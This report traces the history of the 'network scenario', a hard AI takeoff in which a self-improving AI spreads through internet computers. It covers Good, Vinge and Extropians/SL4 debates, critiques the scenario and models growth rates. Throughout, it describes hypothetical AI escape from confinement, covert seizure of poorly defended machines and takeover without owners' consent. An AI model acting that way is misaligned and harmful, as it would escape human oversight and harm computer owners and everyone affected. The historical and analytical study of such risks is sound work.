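# Hard takeoff scenarios in which a self-improving AI spreads through computer networks before anyone can respond

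## What does the scenario claim?

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in minutes, days or at most months. In one version, which this report calls the network scenario, the AI does this by rewriting its own program. It breaks into other people's computers over the internet, runs itself on them and becomes more capable still. By the time people understand what is happening, it has spread too widely for anyone to stop. Members of two mailing lists, Extropians and SL4, argued over this scenario in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when no AI came close to human ability at programming or most other work.

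### Good's explosion and Vinge's Singularity

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, gave the best-known early account of how machines might improve themselves out of human reach in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one again, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the dangers of AI, says Good had already written of an "explosion" of this kind in 1959.

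Good's argument doesn't specify how quickly machines improve. Its opening steps would still hold if each machine took a decade to design its successor, or if each gain were smaller than the last. The argument also doesn't involve computer networks, so the ultraintelligent machine could stay in one room throughout.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added the claim that the change would be fast. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) gave the name "Singularity" to the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which he expected all existing models of the future to fail. He saw four ways to reach it: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.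 He expected it to happen faster than any earlier technical revolution and thought it might catch even the researchers off guard, while they believed they were only adjusting some parameters. He could offer only an analogy, the rise of humankind among the animals, for what would follow "a month or two (or a day or two)" later.

Vinge wrote about a network that becomes a mind, whereas in the network scenario an existing mind takes over the network. He also described a case in which there would be no runaway. A minority of researchers at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave the hardware of the day as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. If they were right, Vinge thought, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work.

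### The two mailing lists

The Extropians list was the discussion forum of the Extropy Institute, an organization of transhumanists, who want to use technology to take humans beyond their present biological limits. Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Institute in 1992, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). The list dates back to 1991, according to lukeprog. Bostrom remembered Anders Sandberg, Alexander Chislenko, Hal Finney and Robin Hanson as among the more thoughtful regulars of the mid-1990s. He said the quality of the posts varied, "putting it mildly", but thought the best were far ahead of what was then in print. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026), which introduces a searchable archive, repeats a Wikipedia list of notable members that also includes the AI pioneer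 Marvin Minsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

Much of the early discussion is gone. In *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) quoted with dismay Harvey Newstrom, who recalled that the list had once been for paying members only, that members could not copy posts to outsiders, and that nobody had archived the first years. The public archive starts in 1996. Any claim about who first put the pieces of the network scenario together is therefore partly a guess.

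Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that lament, was a young AI theorist and later a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit. He started SL4, short for "shock level 4." He held that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know, and level 4 was the highest. According to one member's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, SL4 split from Extropians, and its biggest subject was artificial general intelligence and whether it would be safe by default.

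Before SL4, Yudkowsky tried to address complaints about Extropians with a list that excluded futuristic debate altogether. Announcing it in *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) relayed three standing complaints: there was too little talk of what to do now, nobody had the means to do it, and too many posts were poor. SL4 allowed futuristic debate but moderated it. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" list, one that preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again. The two lists shared members and material. In January 2002, for instance, the novelist Damien Broderick reposted Clemmensen's *Paths to the Singularity* on SL4 after Clemmensen had lost his own copy. The essay had been circulating since 1996.

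### What the words mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves its own ability to make further improvements. A program that rewrites itself to run twice as fast has improved itself once, but the process is recursive only if the faster program is also better at finding the next improvement.

A seed AI is an AI designed to start below or near human ability and become more capable by rewriting itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length plan for building a benevolent seed AI, Yudkowsky (2001) described Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko as in a sense the first attempt at one. Lenat built Eurisko almost entirely out of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some heuristics altered others, including the ones that did the altering. Many of the altered rules crashed, but the program discarded them and kept running. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Eurisko had no general intelligence.

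A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a person's help. The idea comes from John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), and a 1977 novel by another writer described a worm that learns to make itself more intelligent. A botnet is a set of hijacked computers under one controller. Botnets can be built with worms or by other means, and a worm doesn't need a controller once it has been released.

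A soft takeoff is the same rise in AI capability as a hard takeoff, but it takes years or decades. LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* gives two reasons why a takeoff might be soft. The AI's learning method might need more computing power than the hardware can supply, or the AI might have to learn from events in the outside world, which it can't speed up.

The phrases "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" were in ordinary use on the Extropians list by the end of 2001. That December, in *how shall the singularity take off?*, a member who signed as spike asked whether some AIs might turn against progress, as some people do, and whether that would produce a soft takeoff or a string of false starts. Another member replied, in *Who Owns The Singularity?*, that the result would be "hard takeoff or no takeoff".

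The following April, spike66 (2002) recalled in *singularity logic loop* a conversation about "soft takeoff, hard takeoff, etc." at Extro 5, the Extropy Institute's June 2001 conference in San Jose. In the hardest takeoff he knew of, which he attributed to "Eliezer et al", the AI writes all the software it still needs in the last few minutes before the Singularity, with no human guidance. It is then so advanced that it moves every sentient being into a simulation without their noticing. He asked whether the AI would then have to simulate another AI, and so on, because the simulated researchers would still be trying to build one.

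In *Re: singularity logic loop*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied that any superintelligence worthy of the name could do it, but that he knew of only one person who had proposed moving people into a simulation against their will, and he thought it would be wrong. Samantha Atkins (2002), in the same thread, saw no paradox, since the AI could just tell the researchers. Neither objected to the "last few minutes". The exchange is half a joke and shouldn't be read as a forecast, but it shows that people on the list could discuss a takeoff that fast without anyone defending the speed. It also doesn't mention a worm. Hard takeoff was the general idea, and spreading over the internet was one thing that might happen during one.

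There has never been a fixed limit on how long a hard takeoff can take. In June 2001, in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky put it at "days or hours". Two months later, in *Milestones for GISAI* on SL4, Yudkowsky (2001) gave a definition with no time limit, in which the AI has begun a course of self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and does not stop until the AI is well past human intelligence. An AI that took five years to get there unaided would meet the August definition but be too slow for the June one. If an AI instead went from human level to far beyond it in a week, with a thousand engineers working on it around the clock, it would meet only the June definition. LessWrong Wiki later allowed "minutes, days, or months", the range used in the definition at the top of this section.

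Later writers changed both the number used to define takeoff speed and what it measures. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A takeoff that is slow in this sense could still arrive early and change the world within a few years, and *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* argues that the words "slow" and "fast" have caused much wasted argument. "FOOM", a term that appears in debates after 2008, means roughly the same as hard takeoff.

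In May 2002 Robert Bradbury, an Extropians regular, called the hard takeoff scenario "rather questionable", at least in the physical realm. Leitl (2002), in *Re: Post Singularity Earth*, agreed that there are "kinetic limits" on growth, but still expected exponential processes to overtake present-day abilities quickly. Their dispute helps to explain why the internet mattered so much to the network scenario. Factories take time to build, even if an AI designs them, but an AI that could take over existing computers would skip this slowest step.

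### Five claims in one

Taken apart, the network scenario consists of five claims:

1. Improvement feeds on itself. An AI near human ability makes itself better at designing AI, uses the gain to find the next one, and continues until it is far beyond people. A process that ran for a few rounds and then faded would not be enough.
2. Captured computers add ability. The AI becomes more intelligent by running on machines it has broken into. A thousand separate copies, each as clever as the original, are a weaker result, and the scenario usually assumes the stronger one.
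3. The spread outruns human reaction. The AI reaches enough machines to matter before people can notice, agree on what they are seeing, and act.
4. People do not notice the spread, or they notice and cannot reverse it.
5. Nothing that people do beforehand prevents it. The builders fail to keep the AI contained or to give it harmless aims, and the world's computers are open enough for it to get in.

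The scenario requires the AI to spread before people can respond and to keep them from removing it later. These are separate requirements. A program can reach every vulnerable machine in an afternoon and be gone within a month, once owners have cleaned and repaired their computers, while a slow program can stay for years if nobody notices it.

Vinge had already argued in 1993 that no ban on such an AI would hold, because every advance in automation gives its owner too large an advantage, and that confinement would fail too. He compared a confined AI to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely find a way out. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about 32 seconds of the jailers' time, so the jailers would have a few minutes. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist,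 disagreed and held that people could confine such machines and use their results safely. Vinge's argument is persuasive for an AI that is already far faster than its jailers, but it doesn't support the claim that an AI of roughly human ability and speed would escape, and the network scenario begins with an AI of that kind.

Evidence for one of the five claims is often poor evidence for the others. A worm, for example, spreads quickly because many copies repeat the same action. If the copies double every ten minutes and there are enough open machines, one becomes about a million in twenty doublings, or three hours and twenty minutes, but the last copy is no more intelligent than the first. A fast worm is therefore evidence about how quickly software can spread, but not about whether software can make itself intelligent or whether a mind would work if it were split across a million home computers.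 Similarly, an AI that improved itself inside one company's data center would bear out Good's argument without showing that an AI could spread through the internet. Eurisko rewrote its own rules without needing to spread to other computers.

Which claim matters most also depends on whether the AI improves or spreads first. If it improves first, it is already far more able than the people defending the internet when it starts to spread, so it hardly matters whether captured computers make it more intelligent. If it spreads first, because it is stuck at about human level and needs more hardware to get past that, the captured computers have to be useful, and the AI has to break in and hide while being no cleverer than its opponents. People on the lists did not always say which order they had in mind.

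The whole scenario is less likely than any one of its claims. If someone gives each of the five claims an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the whole scenario has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). That assumption matters because the claims depend on each other. A vastly improved AI would presumably also be better at spreading and hiding, so someone who accepts runaway improvement has a reason, which someone who rejects it lacks, to give the later claims higher odds than they would get alone.

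The danger does not disappear if one claim is false. An AI system might self-replicate, meaning that it makes working copies of itself on other people's machines, without becoming more intelligent. That would not be a hard takeoff, but the owners of the machines would still have to remove it.

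## Who proposed it, and what did they say?

The scenario appeared in novels before anyone argued for it on the mailing lists. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program becomes intelligent as it spreads through other people's computers. In Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), two hackers seize much of the world's computing power to fight an enemy, and their own minds grow with it. The idea that the change could be very fast also came from fiction. In his 1993 essay on the Singularity, Vinge credited Greg Bear with a picture of the major changes happening "in a matter of hours", although Bear's story *Blood Music* is about intelligent cells, not computers. List members knew such books and used them in their arguments. When Leitl proposed rules for containing AI experiments in March 2002, Samantha Atkins asked whether he had read James Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*.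 She called its ending a flowery one for an intractable problem.

The psychologist Robert Epstein had also predicted part of the scenario, in a forecast he gave for a 1995 article in *Wired*. Elon University includes the forecast in a collection it keeps. Epstein expected the creators of a true AI program to clone it for safekeeping and then sell it, so that copies would soon turn up in many places. Someone would adapt one of them slightly, "and zoom, off it goes". He thought such a program could easily multiply a millionfold with ten times the bandwidth of the day. His program copies itself without becoming more intelligent. He was fairly relaxed about it, and thought people would gain a lot and might start learning to live with it.

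### Clemmensen's ">Web"

Dan Clemmensen combined the two parts of the scenario, a self-improving AI and its takeover of a computer network, in *Paths to the Singularity*. The surviving text is dated 20 April 1996 and may be the first full version of the network scenario.

Clemmensen began with an entity "modestly more intelligent" than the cleverest human, by which he meant more technically creative. Because the entity is largely software, it can use that creativity to start improving itself at once. It rewrites its own programs until it is making the best possible use of every computer it can get, which he thought would probably be all those on the internet. He expected this phase to end "within a few hours at most" and called the result the ">Web".

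In the next, physical phase, the >Web buys controlling interests in suitable companies, has them build automated machine tools and more computers, and uses the tools to make more tools. Clemmensen thought a planner with only human intelligence would need between a few days and three weeks for this, and that the >Web might do it in hours. It could then build nanotechnological assemblers, machines that construct things atom by atom. He declined to predict what would happen after that.

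The "few hours" is his assertion about how fast a very clever program could work. He offered no calculation for it and did not estimate how long it takes to break into a computer or rewrite a large program. The essay also describes accelerating progress as a curve, but he warned that this was an analogy and not even a "non-rigorous" mathematical model.

Clemmensen expected >Web to be a partnership between a computer system and one or more people, not a pure AI. The people would set goals, recognize patterns and make decisions, while the computer stored, retrieved and calculated. As an outsider, he saw AI research as almost entirely academic and thought it still had major gaps, but he believed a partnership needed no breakthrough in the study of the mind. The computer would present information as moving pictures, much as the video game *Doom* did, and the person would respond with a joystick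 and a microphone. He wrote that existing hardware was probably sufficient and that the missing piece was software.

Clemmensen's essay has a section on dangers. He thought people who felt threatened by the >Web might try to shut down the networks. This would cause havoc, because the economy would depend on them, and probably wouldn't work once the >Web controlled "more than a few computers". He worried that people would stop going to work when they realized their jobs no longer mattered, while the power stations still needed staff for a few more weeks. He also worried that the >Web might do "something weird" if its first human partners were, say, fascists or fundamentalists. Even so, he wanted it built as soon as possible. He argued that delay was futile if the final entity was going to be bad, and that if it was going to be good, everyone who died in the meantime would miss the benefits.

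Clemmensen sounded less comfortable a few months later. Bostrom had suggested on the Extropians list that a single malicious AI could probably wipe out humanity within decades. Clemmensen replied on 3 September 1996 that it would take weeks. He added that such an AI would probably destroy humanity as a side effect unless it actively wanted to preserve it. He was still trying to work out how transhumanists could encourage it to want that. Sandberg instead expected a gradual succession of better and better minds. Clemmensen replied that his own scenario, an experimenter with a workstation and a lot of software, was more likely because the experimenter and software together would be working toward a superintelligence from the start.

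Clemmensen gave the scenario its shortest statement that October, in a thread about "perversion attacks", a phrase from Vinge's fiction that Sandberg took to mean a sneaky takeover of vital systems. Clemmensen described a program that takes over the internet and uses the computing resources to raise its own intelligence. He said the same thing happens in *True Names*. He assumed, among other things, that the internet is vulnerable to such an attack and that the first attacker will win. Sandberg answered that a being smart enough to crack everything "is a myth". Clemmensen replied that each captured machine would make the program cleverer and so better at capturing the next. He thought it might stay hidden by using only idle capacity, and he hoped it would be benign, because he saw no other hope for anyone, including himself.

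Rich Artym, another list member, accepted that such a program was possible but doubted that it would set off an explosion of progress. Artym expected learning machines to arrive long before advanced nanotechnology. He argued that they would then face the same limits to growth that people have always faced, because nobody yet controlled matter at the level of atoms. He therefore expected progress to accelerate sharply after nanotechnology rather than after superintelligence, though he allowed that the two might come close together. Clemmensen's essay already contained a partial answer in its description of weeks of company takeovers and toolmaking. Those weeks are far less plausible than the hours before them, since factories, suppliers and deliveries don't run at the speed of software. But Artym's objection doesn't apply to those first hours, because a program could take over every computer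 on the internet without having any means of building things.

Alexander Chislenko questioned whether the program would need to seize anything. He thought that earning resources legitimately, by offering better search engines or brokering trades online, would be easier for it than antagonizing the whole world. In his view, by the time people were too weak to resist, it would own practically everything anyway. Sandberg was thinking of turning the scenario into a strategy game in which the players are superintelligences competing for the internet.

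In May 1998 Clemmensen listed three assumptions he had made without arguing for them: that the first superintelligence would include a single human, that the change would be instantaneous, and that there would be only one such entity afterwards. He still gave a pure AI a near-zero probability, but he now allowed that the first superintelligence might include a small group in a laboratory or even, he added with a smiley, an internet mailing list. He also replaced the mathematical image of a singularity with a physical one. Very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point until a seed crystal drops in, and then it freezes almost at once. He compared the internet's idle computing power to the supercooled water and a program nobody had written yet to the seed crystal.

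The image makes the suddenness easy to picture but gives no reason to believe in it. Water freezes around a crystal because each molecule can easily join it. Critics of the scenario doubted that a million separate computers could join a mind in the same way.

### "In minutes"

In July 1998 Eugene Leitl, who posted from a Munich university address, adapted Clemmensen's scenario so that the human was "just the primer", needed only to start the process. He wrote that if the future network was suitable for hosting a mind, a "tiny, nonsentient SI nucleus" (SI stands for superintelligence) would be enough to start one. If network security was still as poor as in 1998, the nucleus would take over the net "in minutes", perhaps without interrupting service. The person who had started it would then be disposable.

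Leitl attached two ifs to "in minutes", and he was describing a future network rather than the internet of 1998. He imagined a powerful chip in every cellar, with circuits that software could rearrange, and links of several gigabits per second between them. In the same message he said that a worm of the day could do nothing very constructive, because computers and connections were so "pathetic". On such a future network, he thought, even a beginner superintelligence could work out within days how to build self-copying molecular machines. He wrote that an AI merely indifferent to people would look to them "very much like a Blight", a word from Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* that list members used for a runaway AI that destroys whatever it meets.

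Yudkowsky's best-known line on the subject was a correction of Leitl. On 30 August 1999, after a newcomer asked what people meant by surviving the Singularity, Leitl spoke of crossing "a sea of turmoil". "Untrue," Yudkowsky replied. Given a planetary computer network, some open-source code for a seed AI, and a poorly secured, internet-connected laboratory at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, the whole thing would be over "before anyone has time to panic". He then added, "Or at least that's the idea." The remark is two sentences long and offers no supporting argument. Artym's problem doesn't arise in this scenario, because the nanotechnology laboratory is already built and online.

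Two days later, Leitl raised his underlying disagreement with Yudkowsky, which was about how AI would be created. He wrote that, contrary to what Yudkowsky kept saying, "human-coded AI will never become relevant." He expected AI to come from artificial evolution, in which a computer makes many random variants of a program, keeps the ones that do best, and repeats the process.

Leitl returned to the subject of the network several times in September 2000, in a thread on why an AI would want to be friendly. He asked what would happen if a seed AI took five minutes to reach "god status" by taking over the global networks, a question quoted in J. R. Molloy's reply. Molloy answered, partly in jest, that he could feel some empathy for robots that did this. Leitl held that any AI on the global network was one step from being entirely uncontained, and compared it to a prisoner in a salt mine who needs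 only a single grain of salt to escape. Later that month he predicted that the first AI to form in the network would fill it with mutated copies of itself, which would then compete for scarce computers, whereas Clemmensen had imagined a single entity.

### "Keeping AI at bay"

Leitl gave his fullest account in May 2001, in a thread called "Keeping AI at bay". He had been asking people on the list to stop trying to build such a machine, or at least to "hold the horses until we're ready". Yudkowsky quoted that line and answered that slowing down would increase the danger, and Broderick asked what being ready would mean. Leitl replied on 1 May that he meant reducing the vulnerability, and explained what he was afraid of.

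Leitl argued that hardware improves much faster than people's ability to write software for it, so a growing share of what computers could do goes to waste. He expected the gap to widen with the arrival of chips with rearrangeable circuits, molecular electronics and fast worldwide optical networks, all running "buggy, bloated pieces of man-made code". In his scenario, somebody finds an evolutionary method that uses this hardware "much, much better", breeds the core of an AI with it, and releases it into the network, deliberately or by accident. People lose control "very soon" and may die soon after as a side effect of the way the new ecology feeds itself, without any hostility from the AI. Leitl thought something similar had probably happened once already, when an early form of life displaced the chemistry before it.

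The first half of this is the unused capacity argument, that badly used hardware would let a better program gain a great deal of ability at once. It gives a reason for the suddenness that Clemmensen's crystal only illustrates. If computers are running at a thousandth of what they could do, a program that uses them well can get a thousand times as much out of them without any new machines.

Leitl also explained why he didn't expect people to get there first by copying themselves into computers, which the lists called uploading. The brain has no clean design that an engineer could extract, so an upload would have to simulate neurons in detail, which is slow and uses a lot of power. An AI evolved on the hardware would fit it closely and run many orders of magnitude faster. He hoped that people would eventually find a more efficient way to run uploads and become indistinguishable from the AIs,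 which would remove the threat. But he added that "we're dead meat, too" if the first people to upload grow impatient with everyone else, which he thought might happen.

Sandberg pointed out that the account assumed, without saying so, a sudden jump in software quality. Leitl admitted this within hours. In a second post, he said he was extrapolating from four or five decades of computing, and that there was little data on the size of the gap between typical and best possible software. He said he would be wrong if the researchers on the "lunatic fringe" got good results early, because everyone would rush to copy them and the gap would shrink step by step, without an explosion. The scenario therefore requires the computer industry to ignore a profitable method for decades until somebody perfects it all at once, and Leitl thought the industry was dogmatic enough to do so.

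The second post also describes a milder scenario, in which somebody releases a worm that has no intelligence but uses an evolved search method. The worm would find most of the security holes in the net, which Leitl thought were very numerous, and bring the net down. He expected most of the world's economy to go down with it and insisted that he was not exaggerating, because the future economy he had in mind would depend on the net far more than the economy of 2001 did. Engineers would have to repair the holes before anyone could use the net again. The worm would survive in a subdued form, as a parasite or even a useful partner, and might become part of something like an immune system for the network.

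Leitl called this outcome "very favourable", especially if it came early, because a net repaired in this way would be much harder for a later and cleverer program to capture. He had been gloomier about the same kind of worm the previous September, when he wrote that a dumb worm able to change itself could shut down the net "essentially for good", since one infected machine is enough to restart the infection. Even then, he thought defences built on the same principle might eventually hold it in balance.

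After the milder scenario, Leitl's post describes a horror-film scene, with ominous music, coolant mist drifting through a mountain castle, Igor in a white lab coat, and somebody crying that he can make a BRAIN. Leitl meant that things turn bleak only when people use the method to breed a mind and not just a worm. He said he didn't know how hard it is to create a nucleus, or how capable one could be before its escape became dangerous. He wrote that a chimpanzee would do much more damage than a rodent, and he strongly suggested not trying the experiment.

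Sandberg kept pressing, and doubted in particular that more computing power alone makes a program more intelligent. On 2 May Leitl complained that Sandberg was no fun to argue with, because he saw through "half-baked arguments" too quickly. Leitl's version of the scenario was the most detailed on either list, but he labelled his ideas on how evolution learns to evolve as pure speculation. He guessed that starting such a process, the first step in the scenario, might take "several decades of hard work".

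### "AIs on the Internut"

Later the same month, spike asked whether a seed AI built in 2001 would find enough computers in the world for a fast Singularity. Yudkowsky replied on 25 May that the internet already had enough computing power to go beyond human intelligence, or enough "poorly defended" computing power, a wording he said Leitl and Christine Peterson preferred. He thought that once an AI could predict how proteins fold, it could order what it needed by courier and have nanotechnology in three or four days. He called this "slightly-but-not-extremely optimistic". If he was wrong about the computing power, he expected the AI to just "hum around" without much effect on society, and he did not expect any outcome between these two.

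James Rogers, who knew distributed computing, called the existing infrastructure "totally inadequate" for a fast takeoff across the internet in *AI over the Internet* (2001), because most kinds of program run badly on many computers joined by slow links. He was baffled that so many knowledgeable people believed otherwise.

On 29 May, in *AIs on the Internut*, Leitl (2001) sided with Rogers about the present. He agreed that there was plenty of hardware a program could take over, but judged that it did not look dangerous. Each computer had too few transistors, arranged in the wrong way, and the links between them were slow. The network also branched out from a central backbone like a tree, while he thought a mind would do better on a mesh in which neighbours connect directly, with a few long-distance lines. The situation might be different "several decades in the future", if chips and optical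 networks kept improving. He acknowledged that, despite his assertive tone, he couldn't tell, because he hadn't been there.

This is consistent with what Leitl had written before. The nucleus he described in 1998 needed a network that did not exist yet, and his argument in early May 2001 depended on future chips. Yudkowsky had used Leitl's phrase about poorly defended computing power to make a claim about 2001 that Leitl did not agree with.

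### A date and a number

In 1996 Clemmensen predicted that the Singularity would happen within ten years. The prediction came up again in January 2002, a few days after his lost essay reappeared on SL4, when somebody on the Extropians list referred to the Singularity coming "as predicted in 2006". Yudkowsky said that Clemmensen was the only person he knew of who had predicted that. Clemmensen confirmed this and called the ten-year figure "arbitrary", but he still thought he was right. Under his freezing-water model, a single person or a small group could create a superintelligence without warning, and the breakthrough they needed got smaller as the world's computers got better. He concluded that 2006 was a guess but "not completely ridiculous", though the year passed without a superintelligence.

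Bradbury (2002), in *Singularity and AIs*, preferred 2016 as the date. He could imagine only one smooth path to a Singularity, an "underground breakout" that used the idle computers on the Web, and he saw problems even with that. Without new hardware the AI would reach a limit, and people who noticed it might simply disconnect. He also suggested that the Extropy Institute talk to the developers of volunteer computing projects, such as SETI@Home, about the danger that somebody might misuse the projects to grow an AI. Leitl thought Bradbury was far too optimistic about when small groups would have computers equal to a human mind. He put the takeover well after 2010 and said of Bradbury's 2016 that he "could as well roll a dice".

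The number came from Clemmensen, who wrote on 26 January that there were "at a guess" more than 100 million computers on the internet that an intruder could take over, and that a well-made program could find them without anyone noticing. He gave no source for the number and reported no test of such a program. By then he did expect people to build artificial general intelligence, but only after computers had made them cleverer. Another member, Jeff Davis, suggested that the program might win over the owners of captured machines by making their computers run better. Clemmensen said he had once thought of asking each owner for permission, or at least apologizing afterwards. He now considered the question moot, because nobody would start the takeover without "a reasonable chance of quick success", and after that the superintelligence would make the decisions.

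That spring the scenario was familiar enough to come up in everyday talk about computer security. Clemmensen said in March that the dangerous period had already begun and would last as long as millions of vulnerable machines shared a network. In May, when a worm turned up on the file-sharing service Kazaa, Atkins said it was a long way from that to "a transhuman AI eating the Net". Bradbury agreed that probably nobody knew how to build a seed AI. He wasn't too worried while most people were still on dial-up, but he expected to worry more as fast connections spread.

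### Where the versions part ways

| Version | Designed or evolved? | Who lets it out? | Takeover before or after high intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemmensen, 1996–2002 | Designed, with a person as part of the mind | Its makers, on purpose | After it slightly passes the cleverest human; captured computers supply the rest |
| Leitl, 1998 | Left open, though the same message praises evolved circuits | A person starts it | Before |
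| Yudkowsky, 1999–2001 | Designed | Left open | After |
| Leitl, 2001 | Evolved | Anyone, on purpose or by accident | Largely before |

Yudkowsky's plans for a benevolent AI depend on a designer who can choose its aims, but Leitl held that evolution makes every AI selfish, and that a selfish AI is "malevolent by side effect". Damien Sullivan, another list member, objected that an evolved AI would be a "cryptic mess of intelligent code", too obscure to rewrite itself readily, though he thought people could experiment on it and eventually modify it more easily than a brain. Leitl replied that the mess would be "hacking itself", in a large population and without biology's limits on size and energy. He explained why such programs might be powerful, but not how they would understand their own code well enough to rewrite it.

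How the AI is released affects whether there would be a warning. In Clemmensen's scenario, the builders wait until they expect to win quickly, so the world sees no clumsy early attempts. Leitl allows for accidental release, which can happen at any level of ability. In the milder branch of his scenario, the AI is too weak to do lasting harm, and its failure leaves the network stronger.

In May 2001, Hal Finney wrote that the AI seems to need the network's computers to become superhuman, but may already have to be superhuman to redesign itself for anything as slow and scattered as the internet. He thought nobody knew whether a mind could run on such a network at all. He saw a possible solution in Yudkowsky's suggestion that the AI would need to be superhuman only at designing software.

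In his reply, Yudkowsky gave the network a much smaller role. He had already said that he wouldn't want to develop an AI on the internet initially, and that an AI that had matured on a tightly connected cluster could adapt itself to it later. He now estimated that an AI would be good enough to take off with the internet's help only "a month or two" before it could do so on the fastest supercomputer, and that after another month or two it could manage on whatever hardware its builders had used. He assumed that software was the main constraint and that progress would be smooth. If he was right, his hard takeoff would be delayed by a few months at most even if captured computers were useless to a mind. Leitl's scenario depends on those computers, because his nucleus is small when it gets out and remains a worm unless they make it more capable.

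## Why would self-improvement run away?

Yudkowsky treated the internet's computers as a minor matter because he expected the AI to become more capable mainly by redesigning itself. He based this on Good's feedback argument, in which each machine designs a better one. People on the Extropians list, and in the debates that grew out of it, argued over whether this loop would speed up until nobody could follow it, or whether each improvement would be harder to find than the one before.

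### "Sharp snaps and bottlenecks"

In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky what his estimates of very fast growth were based on, if not comparison with other cases in which intelligence has grown. Yudkowsky replied that he was reasoning from his own design, because nature contains no self-enhancing intelligence to compare with. He predicted that a seed AI would progress by "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", and would improve slowly only while people were helping it or giving it more computing power.

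Yudkowsky argued that each added bit of intelligence either makes the AI efficient enough to keep improving itself or it doesn't. If it does, the AI improves rapidly until it meets a problem it can't solve. Otherwise it stalls. On a slow computer the jump in intelligence might take long enough for people to watch, but he argued that it would still be a jump. He guessed that the first serious stall would come after the AI had optimized its own code and before it reached human intelligence. He expected a long period of adding computers and adjusting the program before anything dramatic happened, and he called his argument "far too rational to be certain".

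Yudkowsky also wrote that all existing AIs behaved like this, but the programs of 1998 supported only half of the claim, because they had stalled and none had snapped forward to anything near human ability. He leaves out a third possibility, in which each improvement makes another one possible but the next one takes longer to find. An AI in that position would keep improving without ever taking off.

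### The growth formula

A simple formula covers all three cases. Let I be the AI's intelligence, in the sense of its ability to design AI, and suppose that the rate at which it improves depends on how intelligent it already is:

dI/dt = c × Iᵖ

The left side is the rate at which I grows. The constant c sets the overall pace, and the exponent p determines how strongly extra intelligence speeds up improvement. If I quadruples, the rate of improvement doubles when p is 0.5, quadruples when p is 1, and rises sixteenfold when p is 2.

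Suppose the AI starts at I = 1. For p below 1, the solution is I = (1 + (1 − p)ct) to the power 1/(1 − p). This is polynomial growth, which never ends, although the percentage gained each year keeps shrinking. At p = 1 the solution is I = eᶜᵗ, which is exponential growth, like compound interest. For p above 1 the percentage gains keep getting faster, and I becomes infinite on a definite date, t = 1/((p − 1)c). With c = 1 per year, the results are:

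| p | I after 2 years | I after 5 years | I after 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 6.2 | 58 | 613 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 148 | 8,103 |
| 1.1 | 9.3 | 1,024 | 10 billion |
| 2 | infinite after 1 year | | |

No real machine becomes infinitely intelligent. A value of p above 1 means that growth accelerates until something outside the formula stops it.

The dispute over runaway improvement is mostly about p, which determines whether each one-percent gain in intelligence takes more or less time than the last. Early results would not settle it. After two years, an AI with p = 0.9 would have reached 6.2 times its starting intelligence and one with p = 1.1 would have reached 9.3 times, a gap that measurement errors could easily hide. After nine years, the second would be more than ten million times as intelligent as the first.

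The pace c matters too, and the arguments on the lists often failed to distinguish it from p. With p = 2 and c = 0.01 per year, the explosion takes a century. With p = 1 and c = 10 per year, growth is only exponential, yet the AI improves about 22,000-fold in its first year, which is still a hard takeoff. There is also no agreed unit of intelligence. Growth that is exponential on one scale is linear on a logarithmic scale, so a value of p means little without a definition of what I measures.

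Bostrom expressed the same question as a ratio in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, he set the rate of change in intelligence equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort put into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to turn that effort into results. If optimization power grows as intelligence I to the power a, and recalcitrance as I to the power r, then the rate of change grows as I to the power p, where p = a − r.

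While people do nearly all the design work, *a* is close to zero, because their effort doesn't depend on how clever the AI is. It rises after what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point after which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. He also thought recalcitrance might fall as AI neared human level, for instance if all but one insight was in place, or if the AI could quickly read what people have written. He concluded that the step from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he didn't rule out decades.

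The guide calls this case weak because an AI would probably have read most of the internet before reaching human level, so it would already have that gain. This has held for large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of online text from the start. The guide also illustrates how far an ordinary project is from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company would save 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast.

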